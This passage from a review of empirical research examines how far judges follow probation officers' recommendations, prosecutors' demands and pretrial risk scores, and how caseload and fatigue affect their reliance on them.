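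The federal and Californian judges were more lenient than the officers in general, and the Iowa judges were more lenient with repeat offenders. When Montreal judges rejected a recommendation, they chose a harsher sentence more often than a lighter one. Freiburger and Hilinski (2011), in *Probation Officers' Recommendations and Final Sentencing Outcomes*, also found high agreement between recommendations and sentences, and most departures were harsher.

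### Taking the seriousness of the crime into account

A bank robber is likely to get both a harsh recommendation and a harsh sentence, so researchers have used regression to test whether the recommendation still predicts the sentence among similar cases. It usually does. In *Process of Sentencing Adult Felons*, Ebbesen and Konecni (1981) coded more than 400 sentencing hearings and more than 1,000 court files from San Diego County in 1976 and 1977. Konecni and Ebbesen (1982) built a causal model from such data in *Analysis of the Sentencing System*. In that model, the severity of the crime, the defendant's record, and whether the defendant was in jail or on bail influenced the probation officer's recommendation, but only the recommendation directly influenced the sentence. What the lawyers said at the hearing had little effect.

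Gornitsky reached a similar result with 376 presentence reports from 1969 to 1976. The officer's recommendation was the main determinant of the sentence, although the severity of the charge also had a significant effect. *Sentencing Recommendations by Probation Officers and Judges* found a close match between recommendations and sentences in a weighted sample of 1,163 Iowa cases from 2003 and 2004. Leifker and Sample (2011), in *Probation Recommendations and Sentences Received*, treat this link as established and examine what influenced the recommendations. They found that factors outside the law had little effect in a small California jurisdiction between 2004 and 2006.

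These regressions can adjust only for factors that somebody recorded. A probation officer and a judge may both notice that a defendant seems remorseful, and if nobody recorded that, the estimated effect of the recommendation will include the effect of the remorse.

The San Diego model also fits equally well whether the officer controls the judge or merely predicts what the judge will do. Suppose an officer knows exactly how a judge weighs the crime, the record and the defendant's bail status, and recommends whatever the judge is about to do. Once a researcher knows the recommendation, those three facts don't help predict the sentence. In a regression, only the recommendation would appear to matter, even if the judge never read it.

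### Recommendations written to please the judge

There is good reason to think some probation officers try to predict what the judge will want. John Rosecrance, who had worked as a probation officer for 15 years, interviewed other officers about their reports. His *Maintaining the Myth of Individualized Justice* (1988) describes officers who sorted defendants into types early in the investigation, based on the offence and criminal record, to try to meet judges' expectations. The type largely settled the recommendation. The officers then collected information on the defendant's social history and attitudes, and arranged it in the report to justify that recommendation.

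The interviews took place in two medium-sized California counties in 1984 and 1985 (Rosecrance 1994, a reprint of the study). Meeting the defendant did not significantly change the officers' views. Prosecutors in both counties usually made specific recommendations, so officers could use these as well as the judge's habits as a guide. An earlier article by Rosecrance, which O'Leary summarises, describes officers who took cues from judges, prosecutors and their own supervisors.

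If this is typical, checking a recommendation against the facts in the report protects a judge less than one might expect, because the officer chose many of those facts to support it. This resembles selective accessibility, the theory that an anchor brings supporting facts to the judge's mind, except that here the officer selects the facts while writing the report.

Interviews can show that probation officers try to please judges, but they are poor evidence of how much this explains the match between recommendations and sentences. Carter and Wilkins tested this explanation by comparing the recommendations that nine federal judges in Northern California received. If officers wrote for the individual judge, lenient judges should have received more recommendations for probation. The share of recommendations that favored probation ranged from 52 to 73 percent across the judges, and the differences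 were not significant. But none of the nine had a reputation for being harsh or lenient, so the officers may have had little difference between judges to adapt to.

The differences between courts were much larger. Officers recommended probation for 73 percent of defendants in a district that often used it and 34 percent in one that seldom did. Judges followed those recommendations 97 percent of the time in the first district and 94 percent in the second. Officers may have set the local practice or learned it from the judges. In Montreal, officers more clearly responded to judges, increasingly making no recommendation as judges became less willing to follow them.

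Other findings are hard to explain if officers only predict what the judge will do. *The Role of the Probation Officer in the Sentencing Process* found that liberal and conservative officers made significantly different recommendations, as did male and female officers, and that the actual sentences differed in the same way. An officer's politics shouldn't affect such a prediction, and shouldn't affect the sentence if the judge ignores the recommendation. This is fairly good evidence that recommendations influence judges, provided that the different kinds of officer handled similar cases.

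*Criminal Sentencing and the Court Probation Office* (Kingsnorth, Cummings and colleagues, 1999) examined a sample of felony sexual assault cases. Probation officers recommended a more severe sentence than the plea agreement in 29 percent of their reports, and judges rejected almost all of these recommendations. Strongly anchored judges should have accepted more of them, and officers who cared only about matching the judge would have learned to stop making them. The agreement between the lawyers seems to have mattered more than the officer's opinion. In another 23 percent of negotiated cases, the parties waived the probation officer's involvement.

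These studies suggest that recommendations and sentences influence each other. Officers learn what their court considers normal, and differences between officers that are unrelated to the judge probably still affect some sentences. The rate at which sentences match recommendations can't show how large each influence is.

### What random assignment or a withheld recommendation could show

A court could separate the two by assigning cases to officers by lottery. Strict and lenient officers would then have similar defendants on average, and a researcher could calculate:

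influence = (probation rate with lenient officers − probation rate with strict officers) / (rate at which lenient officers recommend probation − rate at which strict officers do)

One of the Northern California officers recommended probation in 46 of 58 cases (79 percent), and another in 22 of 55 (40 percent). Suppose a lottery had assigned their cases and judges had granted probation to 75 percent of the first officer's defendants and 45 percent of the second's. The officers' influence would be (75 − 45) / (79 − 40) = 0.77, meaning that about three-quarters of the difference between their recommendations would have appeared in the judges' decisions. If the judges had ignored the recommendations, both groups would have received probation equally often and the influence would be 0. But the court assigned cases partly by geography, and defendants from San Francisco may have differed from those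 in the rural north.

A lottery would measure the influence of the whole report, though, not just the number. According to O'Leary, 17 states let officers include any information they consider relevant. Many agencies also ask officers to interpret the facts, for example by judging a defendant's attitude to the crime. A strict officer may therefore write a report that would lead to a harsh sentence even without the recommendation.

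An experimenter can isolate the effect of a recommendation by removing it and leaving the rest of the report unchanged. Hine, McWilliams and Pease did something close to this in 1978 with 108 English magistrates, most of whom are lay judges who handle less serious cases. As Campbell and colleagues describe it, 46 of the magistrates sentenced 12 sample cases using reports without a recommendation, while another group used reports with one. The recommendations affected the sentences, and Thorpe reached a similar conclusion a year later.

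This experiment is better evidence of influence than any match rate, because the officer's ability to predict a magistrate can't explain why the same case gets a different sentence without the recommendation. It isn't evidence of bias, since the recommendations may have been informative. The sentences were also hypothetical, which is one of the main weaknesses of the vignette studies too.

A study by Davis, which Carter and Wilkins describe, followed 11,638 people whom California courts placed on probation between 1956 and 1958. Courts later revoked the probation of 27 percent of those whom the officer had recommended for it and 37 percent of those whom the officer had recommended against. The recommendations were therefore somewhat informative, but nearly two-thirds of the people whom officers thought unsuitable completed their probation. The ten-point gap may also overstate the officers'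 foresight, because an officer who had opposed probation might have supervised the person less helpfully.

The Iowa data are similar. Of the 57 repeat offenders who avoided custody against the officers' advice, 15 broke the terms of their probation or faced new charges. By the end of the study, another 22 had completed their supervision and most of the rest were still under it. Judges presumably spared the more promising people, so these results can't show how the other 73 would have done. But they suggest that Iowa's judges had some reason not to follow the officers every time.

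### Prosecutors' demands in China

In the German vignettes, a prosecutor's demand influenced sentences even when the materials described it as random. In real cases, prosecutors' demands and probation officers' recommendations also reflect the seriousness of the crime.

Lin and colleagues analysed 520 criminal sentences from China and concluded that prosecutors' recommendations markedly influenced prison terms, fines and periods of probation, an effect they call anchoring. The link appeared weaker when the defendant had a lawyer, when the court convicted the defendant of a different crime from the one charged, and when relevant circumstances changed during the trial.

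The weaker links aren't stronger evidence for anchoring than for simple agreement. If a trial reveals that the defendant has compensated the victim, for example, the prosecutor's recommendation is out of date, and even a judge who had never heard it would give a sentence further from it than usual. A defence lawyer could weaken the anchor by adding a second recommendation, as the defence's number did in Imhoff and Nickolaus's experiment. But defendants with lawyers may also have more complicated cases, in which a prosecutor and a judge working independently would be more likely to disagree.

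Bargaining could also explain why sentences match prosecutors' recommendations. Under China's plea leniency system, a defendant who admits guilt and accepts punishment can receive a lighter sentence. Courts should generally adopt the prosecutor's recommendation in such cases under a 2018 law, and prosecutors should generally recommend an exact sentence instead of a range under guidance from 2019. A judge may therefore adopt the recommended sentence because the defendant has accepted it and the law supports adopting it, without being anchored by it.

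In a sample of 32,916 drunk-driving judgments, courts adopted recommendations at an extremely high rate both before and after the 2018 law. The law therefore can't have created the agreement, which makes the legal explanation less likely for at least this crime. More precise recommendations do seem to leave judges less room. After adjustment for other differences between cases, the effect on sentences differed significantly between exact figures and ranges, and between ranges and more general recommendations.

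The difference between exact figures and ranges could arise even if exact numbers are not stronger anchors. Part of it is almost automatic, because a judge who accepts a range still has to choose a sentence within it. Prosecutors may also give an exact figure when they already know what the court will do. Drunk driving, for example, is a common crime, and prosecutors and courts may have settled over the years on what each version of it deserves. In an unusual case, a cautious prosecutor might offer a range, and the judge would be more likely to disagree with any figure within it. The comparison can adjust for recorded features, such as a prior conviction, but not for how confident the prosecutor was.

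### Inflated demands in Europe

*Prosecutors as sentencers?* (McClure, 2025) explains that prosecutors in continental Europe may deliberately demand a higher sentence than they want because they expect judges to go a little lower. Judges know this and subtract the extra. Both sides know the "going rate", the usual sentence for a common crime. The paper is theoretical and presents no new data, but the problem it describes would affect almost any study of demands in real cases.

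Suppose the usual sentences for three thefts are 10, 20 and 30 months. The prosecutor always demands 10 percent more, so the demands are 11, 22 and 33 months. The judge imposes the usual sentences and would have done so without hearing any demand. No sentence matches the demand, yet demands and sentences correlate perfectly. So neither the match rate nor the correlation measures how much the demands influenced the judge.

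The amount added can also depend on the judge. McClure suggests that a prosecutor may ask for more from a judge who usually makes large reductions and less from one who accepts whatever the prosecutor proposes. High demands would then go to the judges who move furthest from them, and a comparison across judges would understate the influence of a demand. A prosecutor who recommends a sentence before trial usually can't tailor it to the judge, so researchers might learn more from these early recommendations than from the closing speech. But most continental systems either don't keep detailed data on what prosecutors recommend or don't share them with researchers.

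Many minor cases are decided without a trial, through a penal order in which the prosecutor proposes a sentence in writing. In countries such as Germany and Czechia, the order needs a court's approval, and McClure reports that courts accept most of these proposals. The judge decides from the file without seeing the defendant, and so has less information to weigh against the prosecutor's figure. But prosecutors use penal orders for simpler cases, and they may propose a mild sentence so that the defendant won't object. We would therefore expect courts to accept most proposals even without anchoring.

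### When prosecutors change their demands

A better test is possible when a prosecutor's office changes its demands for reasons unrelated to the cases. This happened in Philadelphia after Lawrence Krasner became district attorney on a promise of reform. In February 2018 the office told its prosecutors to seek shorter sentences but gave no specific targets. In March 2019 it set targets, including a three-year cap on supervision for felonies. The 2019 limits applied both to plea offers and to prosecutors' recommendations to judges after defendants rejected an offer.

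Nguyen and Ouss (2026), in *Prosecutorial Guidelines and Courtroom Workgroups*, compared how sentences changed in Philadelphia and in the rest of Pennsylvania. They used 45,338 felony cases from 2017 to 2020, about 6,000 of them from Philadelphia. They excluded drug possession and dealing cases, which other reforms had affected. In Philadelphia, they kept only cases with experienced prosecutors.

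| Change compared with the rest of Pennsylvania | After the 2018 policy | After the 2019 policy |
|---|---|---|
| Total sentence, including probation | −7.1 months (13%) | −12.7 months (23%) |
| Time in custody | −4.0 months (10%) | −8.4 months (20%) |
| Chance of a custodial sentence over two years | −4 percentage points | −6 percentage points |

The seriousness of the cases is an unlikely explanation. Philadelphia's cases became somewhat more serious over the period, which should have made sentences longer. Nguyen and Ouss adjusted for the recorded differences and found no sign that prosecutors had begun to drop the most serious charges more often.

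Bargaining, however, explains part of the effect. In a negotiated plea, the defendant accepts the conviction and the prosecutor's proposed sentence, while in an open plea, the defendant admits guilt and leaves the sentence to the judge. Once the 2019 policy limited what prosecutors could ask for after a failed negotiation, the defence had less to lose by leaving the sentence to the judge. The share of Philadelphia cases that ended in a negotiated plea fell from 43 percent under the first policy to 34 percent under the second, while the share that went to trial or ended in an open plea rose from 29 to 36 percent.

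The shorter sentences therefore reflect lower plea offers, lower demands in front of judges, and defendants' decisions to leave the sentence to a judge. A researcher can't isolate the effect of the lower demands by looking only at sentences judges chose, because the policy also changed which defendants came before them. Both policies were also public. A judge who read the 2018 memo would have learned that most probation violations happen in the first year, which is a reason to shorten supervision even if the prosecutor in the case doesn't recommend a specific length.

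McClure, drawing on work by Drápal and Dusek, describes a similar episode in Czechia. The head of the prosecution service told prosecutors to recommend more fines, and judges became more willing to accept such recommendations. But the judges knew about the instruction and may have been following what they saw as official policy.

### How court records compare with vignettes

Konecni and Ebbesen studied sentencing in San Diego with simulations as well as court records. They interviewed eight judges, sent judges a questionnaire, collected ratings of the factors that matter, and ran three experiments with invented cases. The methods produced different findings about what influences a sentence, which reduced the researchers' confidence in all of them. An experiment with invented cases can show that a number affected an answer, but most leave out pressures present in real cases, such as the plea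 agreements that overrode probation officers in the sexual assault cases.

Court records also cover thousands of sentences that people went on to serve, and the Philadelphia results make it hard to argue that prosecutors' demands have no effect outside the laboratory. But none of these records shows what sentence the same judge would have given without hearing a number, so nobody can calculate an anchoring index or a pass-through from them. The Maryland worksheets came much closer to providing that comparison, because the copying errors that Bushway and colleagues found changed the number but not the case. A court could measure how strongly its own officers influence its judges by withholding the recommendation from a random sample of reports until the judge had written down a provisional sentence.

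## Does a heavy caseload make judges lean more on recommendations?

None of the court studies described so far compares busy judges with less busy ones. A judge with less time to read the file would plausibly rely more on a probation officer's proposal, and some judges have suspected something similar of themselves. Richard Posner, then a federal appeal judge, wrote in 1996 that heavy caseloads had made appeal courts defer more to the trial judges they review. "Busy" can mean several things, which may have different effects.

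A heavy caseload can mean that a judge has little time for each case, that the court has a long queue, or that the judge is tired after many decisions in a row. A long queue doesn't have to shorten the time for each case, because the court can make people wait instead. A judge can also be tired on a day with enough time for every case.

Researchers often study workload through vacancies, periods when a judge's seat is empty. The remaining judges can work faster or let the backlog grow. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, found that one seat left empty for 12 months was associated with a 2-percentage-point rise in the share of cases pending for three years or more. So a vacancy means more work per judge, but not necessarily less attention to each case.

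### What Israeli judges did with extra time

In 2012 Israel appointed six senior registrars, who have a judge's powers in small civil cases, to two of its six magistrates' court districts. The authorities wanted to try out evening hearings, so they chose courts near shops, parking and security guards, regardless of how busy the courts were. New civil cases per judge fell by 12 percent in one district and 16 percent in the other, and hardly changed elsewhere.

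Engel and Weinshall (2020), in *Manna from Heaven for Judges*, compared 1,925 small claims that courts closed in 2011 or 2014. They left out the claims that the new registrars decided, so the results describe how the existing judges used the time they gained:

| | Districts with new registrars, 2011 → 2014 | Other districts, 2011 → 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Judge decided the claim on its merits | 20% → 42% | 21% → 21% |
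| Judge heard a witness | 55% → 67% | 58% → 56% |
| Average length of the judgment, in pages | 1.4 → 2.5 | 1.6 → 1.5 |
| Plaintiff won the whole claim | 9% → 26% | 11% → 10% |
| Average share of the claim that the plaintiff recovered | 32% → 47% | 34% → 36% |

Cases did not end significantly sooner, so the judges seem to have spent the extra time on each case. This implies that before 2012 they had coped with their workload by doing less on each claim, which affected who won. Engel and Weinshall suggest several reasons why this hurt plaintiffs, including that a plaintiff needs court time to prove the claim and that a hurried judge may find it easier to leave things as they are.

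Nobody gave these judges a recommended award, so the study can't show whether they would have followed one more closely when they were busy. But the judges did see the sum each plaintiff claimed before deciding. When the caseload fell, awards moved closer to the claimed sums, which is the opposite of what we would expect if a heavy caseload increased the influence of that number. This is only a hint, because the extra time also gave plaintiffs a better chance to prove that they deserved the money.

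The changes are surprisingly large for a modest cut in caseload. The share of claims decided on the merits doubled after cases per judge fell by about a seventh. Only two districts gained registrars, so some other local change between 2011 and 2014 may explain part of the difference.

### Appeal courts that deferred more

The clearest evidence that busy judges follow someone else's decision comes from U.S. appeals courts. In 2002 the Justice Department began rushing through a backlog of deportation cases, and tens of thousands of people appealed to the federal courts. Most of these appeals went to the Second Circuit, which covers New York, and the Ninth Circuit, which covers California and other western states. Their caseloads grew by more than 40 percent.

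Huang (2011), in *Lightened Scrutiny*, studied civil appeals from trial courts. The judges who heard the immigration cases also heard these appeals, which had nothing to do with deportation, so a change in their outcomes is probably due to the extra work. From 1999 to 2001, the appeal court overturned at least part of the trial judge's decision in about 10 percent of civil appeals in the Second Circuit and 13 percent in the Ninth. Three years into the surge, the extra caseload had lowered both rates by about 4 percentage points, or roughly a third. The rate in the other circuits stayed fairly flat.

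An earlier episode supports the same explanation. Between 1996 and 1998, five of the Second Circuit's 13 seats became vacant. Reversals fell, then recovered soon after the Senate filled four of the seats. Politics can't easily explain both the fall and the recovery, because the departures and the new appointments each raised the share of judges chosen by Democratic presidents. People also don't seem to have started bringing weaker appeals, since the number of civil appeals followed the same smooth trend as in other circuits.

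These courts worked faster and also let more of the trial judges' decisions stand. However, Huang's data don't identify individual judges and can't show how this change happened. The judges may have trusted the trial court more, but they may also have heard fewer oral arguments, relied more on their staff, or avoided reversals because a reversal takes longer to write.

Even if the judges did trust the trial court more, that might have been sensible. Huang quotes Calvert Magruder, an appeal judge who thought appeal judges had a better chance of being right mainly because they had "more time for reflection and study". Without that time, they have more reason to defer. Huang warns that an overloaded court that forced itself to review decisions more closely might introduce errors instead of correcting them. A trial judge's ruling also differs from a sentencing recommendation because it is seldom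 just a number and the law often requires appeal judges to defer to it.

### Vacancies and the federal guideline range

In trial courts, people other than judges also respond to a shortage of judges. In *Resource Constraints and the Criminal Justice System*, Yang studied all 433 federal judicial vacancies from 1999 to 2010. Judges might choose to leave when their court is especially busy or quiet, so Yang also looked separately at vacancies caused by a judge's death or by a judge qualifying for a pension.

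When a tenth of a court's seats were empty, prosecutors were between 0.12 and 0.84 percentage points more likely to drop a case after an arrest, depending on the method. Among the defendants they prosecuted, the share who pleaded guilty rose by 0.15 to 0.29 points, and the share who went to prison fell by 0.29 to 0.67 points. Yang attributes these changes mainly to prosecutors, who seem to have dropped weaker cases and offered better deals to avoid trials. The total time from arrest to outcome did not change significantly.

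Yang's results therefore concern how the whole system saved judges' time and don't show whether judges followed recommendations more. They do suggest an indirect way this could happen, because a negotiated guilty plea often gives the judge a proposed outcome that both sides already accept.

*Two Essays in Empirical Law and Economics* (Best, 2014), a dissertation, addresses the question more directly. It examined 424,465 federal sentences from 1999 to 2006 and used the deaths of 14 judges to estimate the effect of vacancies. With a tenth of the seats empty, the share of sentences below the guideline range fell by about 4 percentage points, from roughly 40 percent. The share at the exact minimum of the range rose by almost the same amount, and the average sentence grew by two months. Vacancies had little effect when a judge had taken senior status, as we would expect if the extra work caused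 these changes, because many judges continue to hear cases in this form of semi-retirement.

So busy judges do seem to have stayed inside the range more often, but they may have done so to avoid paperwork. Best suggests that overworked judges gave the lowest sentence that needed no special justification and carried little risk of an appeal. The large number of sentences at the exact minimum fits this explanation well. If the range had only influenced judges' opinions more strongly, many should still have gone below it, but by less. Most of these sentences also date from before 2005, when the guidelines were still mandatory.

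Best found longer sentences during vacancies, while Yang found fewer people going to prison. Both could be right about different groups of defendants. If prosecutors drop their weakest cases when judges are scarce, the remaining defendants may be people judges would treat more harshly anyway. Best adjusted for the seriousness of the crime and the criminal record, but prosecutors know more about a case than the database contains. A change in the cases, rather than in the judges, could therefore explain some of the drop in below-range sentences.

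Other research on guidelines and caseload is just as mixed. Engel and Weinshall cite work by Sisk, Heise and Morriss in which judges with more criminal cases were more likely to adopt the guidelines, perhaps to save labour. They also cite a study by Johnson that found no significant link between caseload and sentencing in Pennsylvania. Yang notes that Epstein, Landes and Posner found no significant effect of caseload on the share of federal sentences outside the guideline range.

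### Are tired judges different?

A well-known study by Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso (2011) suggests that fatigue has a large effect. The researchers analysed 1,112 rulings by Israeli parole boards, which worked in three sessions a day separated by meal breaks. Prisoners whose cases came first in a session succeeded about 65 percent of the time. The rate fell close to zero by the end of the session and returned to about 65 percent after the break. Danziger and colleagues suggested that tired judges fall back on the easy option of leaving the prisoner where they are.

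Weinshall-Margel and Shapard objected that the order of the cases was not random. People involved in the hearings told them that prisoners without a lawyer, who are less likely to get parole, usually went last. Danziger and colleagues replied that the decline remained after they accounted for whether prisoners had a lawyer.

Glöckner (2016), in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited*, showed that a similar pattern could appear even if the judges never tired and the cases came in random order. Favourable rulings took 7.4 minutes on average and unfavourable ones 5.2. Glöckner simulated a judge who postpones any case that looks too long for the time left before a break, and begins the next session with it. In the simulation, 12 percent of favourable cases would fit into the last five minutes, compared with 46 percent of unfavourable ones. The cases just before a break are therefore mostly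 refusals, and the postponed favourable cases raise the success rate just after it. The simulated judge decided every case without error or bias, yet the success rate fell almost as steeply as in the real data.

This explanation works only if the judge has some idea of how long the next case will take, and Danziger and colleagues say that the boards did not know its details in advance. Glöckner therefore repeated the simulation with a judge who couldn't predict the length of the next case. The simulation still produced a decline, but only of about 15 percent, when he dropped the last 5 percent of cases in each session, as the original study had, and assumed that successive rulings were slightly correlated. The simulations make it likely that the original study overestimated the effect of fatigue, but they can't rule one out.

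Glöckner calculates that the fall in the success rate corresponds to an effect size (d) of 1.96, larger than in any of the German anchoring experiments. Another reason to doubt an effect this large is that 23 laboratories tested 2,142 people for the kind of mental exhaustion Danziger and colleagues suggested as a cause, and found an effect of 0.04, which was not statistically significant.

*The Effects of Decision Fatigue on Judicial Behavior* (Hemrajani and Hobert, 2024) found a smaller decline in traffic court records from Pulaski County, Arkansas, for 2019 and 2020. At a driver's first hearing, which typically lasts about a minute, the chance that the judge would dismiss a charge fell from around 30 percent at the start of a session to under 18 percent at the end. Glöckner's explanation seems less likely here, because a judge has little reason to postpone a one-minute hearing until after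 lunch. Court staff also said that the order of cases was effectively random.

These results are more relevant to recommendations than the parole study is. A traffic charge rests on a police officer's account, and the easiest thing for a judge to do is accept it. Judges accepted it more often as the session went on, which may mean that tired judges defer more to the officer. The pattern did not appear at trials, which last an hour or two, but far fewer cases reached that stage.

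Fines in the same court allow a rare test with numbers. Drivers who pay at the court window instead of attending a hearing pay the maximum fine, which makes it a convenient figure for a tired judge to adopt. Hemrajani and Hobert expected fines to rise toward that maximum during the session, but the time of the hearing had no significant effect on them. Even if fatigue makes judges more willing to accept an officer's charge, it doesn't seem to have drawn them toward this familiar number.

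### Numbers from the judge's own docket

The other cases a judge has seen can also affect how the judge uses a recommendation. Leibovitch (2016), in *Relative judgments*, argues that judges rank each case against the rest of their caseload. Random assignment gives some judges milder cases than others, and Leibovitch found that judges with milder caseloads gave longer sentences. They were also more likely to use the guidelines' range for aggravated cases or to go above the recommended range altogether. An assault may look serious to a judge who mostly handles thefts, and fairly ordinary to one who has just worked through a series of armed robberies. The guideline recommendation would be the same for both judges, but they would be likely to depart from it in different ways.

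Srinivasan (2023), in *Judicial Scarring*, studied how a single extreme case affects later sentences, using 117,915 felony sentences by 56 judges in Cook County, Illinois, which includes Chicago. First-degree murder there usually carries 20 to 60 years. In the ten days after judges sentenced someone for it, they gave other defendants sentences that were 97 days (13 percent) longer on average, relative to judges in the same courthouse who had not sentenced a murderer around that time. The increase was 186 days larger for defendants of the murderer's race than for others, and 211 days larger for those facing the more serious felony charges.

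A defendant's prison sentence should have no bearing on the next defendant's, as in the experiments where judges sentenced two unrelated defendants. If the number of years caused the increase, this is a clear case of anchoring outside the laboratory. Srinivasan calls the result consistent with anchoring but can't rule out other explanations, such as that a judge who has just heard about a murder may be angry or more worried about violence. If the number matters, a 60-year sentence should increase later defendants' sentences more than a 20-year one does, whereas an emotional reaction would depend more on the details of the murder.

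Serious cases made judges more lenient in Leibovitch's data but harsher in Srinivasan's. The two studies may be measuring different effects. A judge's sense of what is normal probably builds up over hundreds of cases, while one very long sentence may stay in mind for only a few days.

Both results make workload harder to study. A court that becomes busier often receives a different mix of cases, which can change sentences by itself. A busy judge also sees more numbers in a week, and some of them could compete with a recommendation and weaken its effect, as the two sides' demands did in Imhoff and Nickolaus's experiment.

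### The missing measurement

As far as we know, nobody has measured how strongly the same recommendation influences judges under different caseloads. Best's study comes closest, but it measures how often judges stayed within the range rather than how far a sentence moves when only the recommended number changes.

The direction of the caseload effect is also uncertain. Huang's results suggest that busy judges defer more, and judges who read less of a file have less information to weigh against a recommendation. But most time limits in laboratory studies did not strengthen anchoring, and judges who see many similar cases may come to need recommendations less, as Maryland's judges perhaps did with property crimes.

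Court records could provide an estimate if researchers combined two kinds of accident that they have so far studied separately: copying errors like Maryland's, and changes in caseload caused by a judge's death or the arrival of new registrars. With enough worksheets from courts that had experienced both, a researcher could estimate:

sentence = A × correct months + P × mistaken months + Q × mistaken months × extra caseload + other factors

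Here the sentence is in months, and extra caseload is the number of cases per judge above the court's usual level. P is the pass-through at the usual caseload, and Q is the missing estimate. If Q is positive, each mistaken month changes the sentence more when the court is busy. The other factors would have to include the mix of cases, the caseload itself, and any change in the effect of correct months when the court is busy.

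Testing this would take a lot of data. Comparing a busy half of the cases with a quiet half doubles the margin of error, so detecting a difference half as large as the average effect takes about 16 times as many mistakes as detecting the average effect itself. For Maryland, that would be more than 27,000 mistakes. The researcher would also need to know who missed each one. In a busy court, lawyers and probation agents are probably hurried too, and may miss mistakes they would normally correct before the judge saw them.

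An experiment could better separate the different meanings of "busy." Judges would spend a morning sentencing written cases, each with a probation officer's proposal that the researchers had randomly set high or low. Some judges would get 6 files and others 18, with the same mix of crimes, so that the time per case varied. To test the effect of a queue, the researchers could tell some judges that many more files were waiting, without giving them less time. They would shuffle the files to separate the effect of fatigue from that of case type. Comparing the anchoring index across groups would then show whether the proposals had more influence on judges who were hurried, tired or facing a queue.

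To tell bias from sensible reliance, the researchers would also need to give some judges the same files without a proposal. If hurried judges in this group disagreed with one another much more than unhurried ones did, some of the hurried judges' extra reliance on proposals could be reasonable. Another group could see a number they knew was random, and any extra movement toward it among the hurried judges would be anchoring.

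## Do judges follow risk scores produced by software?

Courts in Wisconsin and Utah have run experiments that withheld recommendations from judges in a random sample of cases. These recommendations came from software rather than a probation officer. The experiments concern pretrial release, in which a judge decides soon after an arrest whether the defendant can leave jail on a promise to return or must first deposit money (cash bail).

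### How a score becomes a recommendation

Most of these tools are simpler than the word "algorithm" suggests. Kentucky has used one since 1976, according to the Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides how algorithms and humans interact in judges decisions about bail*. The version it introduced in March 2011 was a checklist. A court officer answered yes-or-no questions about the defendant's record, the current charge and other details, such as whether the defendant had a verified local address, then added up the points. A total of 0 to 5 meant low risk, 6 to 13 moderate and 14 to 24 high. Albright (2025) explains in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* that the officer then phoned a judge, who heard the risk level but not the points and decided within a few minutes.

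More than 40 U.S. counties use the Public Safety Assessment, which combines the defendant's age with eight facts about criminal history, using weights that its designers derived from 750,000 cases. It produces a score from 1 to 6 for the risk of missing court, another for the risk of a new arrest, and a yes-or-no flag for violent crime.

Someone has to choose which risk scores call for release, and that choice depends on how much risk the public should accept. In June 2011 Kentucky's legislature recommended that judges release anyone at low or moderate risk, meaning a score below 14 points, without requiring money. This covered 90 percent of defendants, although judges had been releasing only 32 percent on those terms. Albright calculates that a cut-off of below 4 points, applied to the same predictions, would have matched the judges' existing practice.

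*Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) points out that a risk score predicts what a defendant will do if released without cash bail, but not whether bail would change that. Bail might stop one defendant from committing a crime and make another with the same score more likely to commit one. A judge who departs from a recommendation may therefore agree with the score but disagree about whether bail would help.

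### Two trials that withheld the score

In Dane County, Wisconsin, court staff numbered cases in the order they arrived. In even-numbered cases only, the judge received a printout with the scores, a recommendation and the criminal history they were based on, according to *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020). In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024), Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues analysed interim data from about 40 percent of the trial's cases.

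Imai and colleagues report a Utah trial that randomised by defendant. The judges held no hearings and worked online, using the charges, the arresting officer's sworn account, any record search they chose to run and, for about half of the defendants, the risk assessment.

The researchers knew the recommendation in every case, whether or not the judge had seen it. "Released" in the table means released without cash bail:

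| | Dane County | Four Utah counties |
|---|---|---|
| First arrests analysed | 1,891 | 9,855 |
| Recommendation was release | 64% | 65% |
| Judge released, without the score | 74.8% | 18.3% |
| Judge released, with the score | 74.4% | 23.6% |
| Judge matched the recommendation, without the score | 69.9% | 42.3% |
| Judge matched the recommendation, with the score | 75.5% | 48.3% |

Judges' agreement with the recommendations rose by about six percentage points in both places, even though the Wisconsin judges were more lenient than the recommendations and the Utah judges far harsher. In Dane County the overall release rate hardly changed, because judges became harsher when the recommendation was cash bail and more lenient when it was release. Opposite shifts also cancelled out when French trainee judges used the official child support scale. In Utah nearly all the change was toward leniency.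 When the recommendation was release, judges made that decision in 28 percent of cases with the score and would have done so in 20 percent without it.

The scores influenced judges slightly, removing about a fifth of the disagreements in Dane County and a tenth in Utah. The true influence may be somewhat larger, because the same judges decided cases with and without the score. A judge who learns from the printouts which facts matter can apply that knowledge to later cases without one, and Imai and colleagues assume that this didn't happen. The effect may also depend on the particular judges. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) explores this by dividing the Dane County cases among simulated judges who respond to the tool in different ways.

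Neither trial shows that the influence was bias. The scores carry information, and the Dane County printout also set out the defendant's record, which a judge might otherwise have missed.

### Did the judges decide better with the score?

This is hard to measure, because nobody can observe how a person given cash bail would have behaved without it. Ben-Michael and colleagues count two kinds of mistake:

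mistakes = released people who misbehave + people given cash bail who would have behaved if released

Researchers can count only the first group. But the size of the second group is the number of people who would have behaved if released, minus the number judges released who did behave. Random assignment makes the number who would have behaved about the same with and without the score, so it cancels out when researchers compare the two.

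Suppose each group has 1,000 defendants. Without the score, judges release 700, of whom 600 behave and 100 do not. With the score, they release 720, of whom 630 behave and 90 do not. The score has then prevented 10 mistaken releases and 30 unnecessary demands for cash bail, regardless of how many of the 1,000 would have behaved if released.

In Dane County, judges followed the recommendations a little more often when they had the score, but the score made no significant difference to either kind of mistake. This held for missed court dates, new crimes and violent crimes.

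The more harm one attributes to cash bail in itself, the wider the range of other assumptions under which the Utah judges did better with the score, largely because they imposed less cash bail when they saw it.

### Statewide reforms that faded

A 2011 Kentucky law required judges to consider a defendant's risk level. Megan Stevenson's *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), using data on more than a million criminal cases, found a significant change in the bail judges set but only a small increase in the number of people released. A change in the type of bail need not change who stays in jail, because a defendant who can pay gets out either way. The effects faded as judges returned to their earlier habits. Missed court dates and pretrial crime rose along with releases.

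Virginia had a similar experience with sentencing. The state adopted its risk assessment for drug and property offenders in 2002, hoping to send fewer people to prison. An early version of Stevenson and Doleac's *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* reported that high scores led to longer sentences and low scores to shorter ones, but that judges appeared to use the scores less over time. The published version (2024) found no detectable gain in public safety or fall in incarceration.

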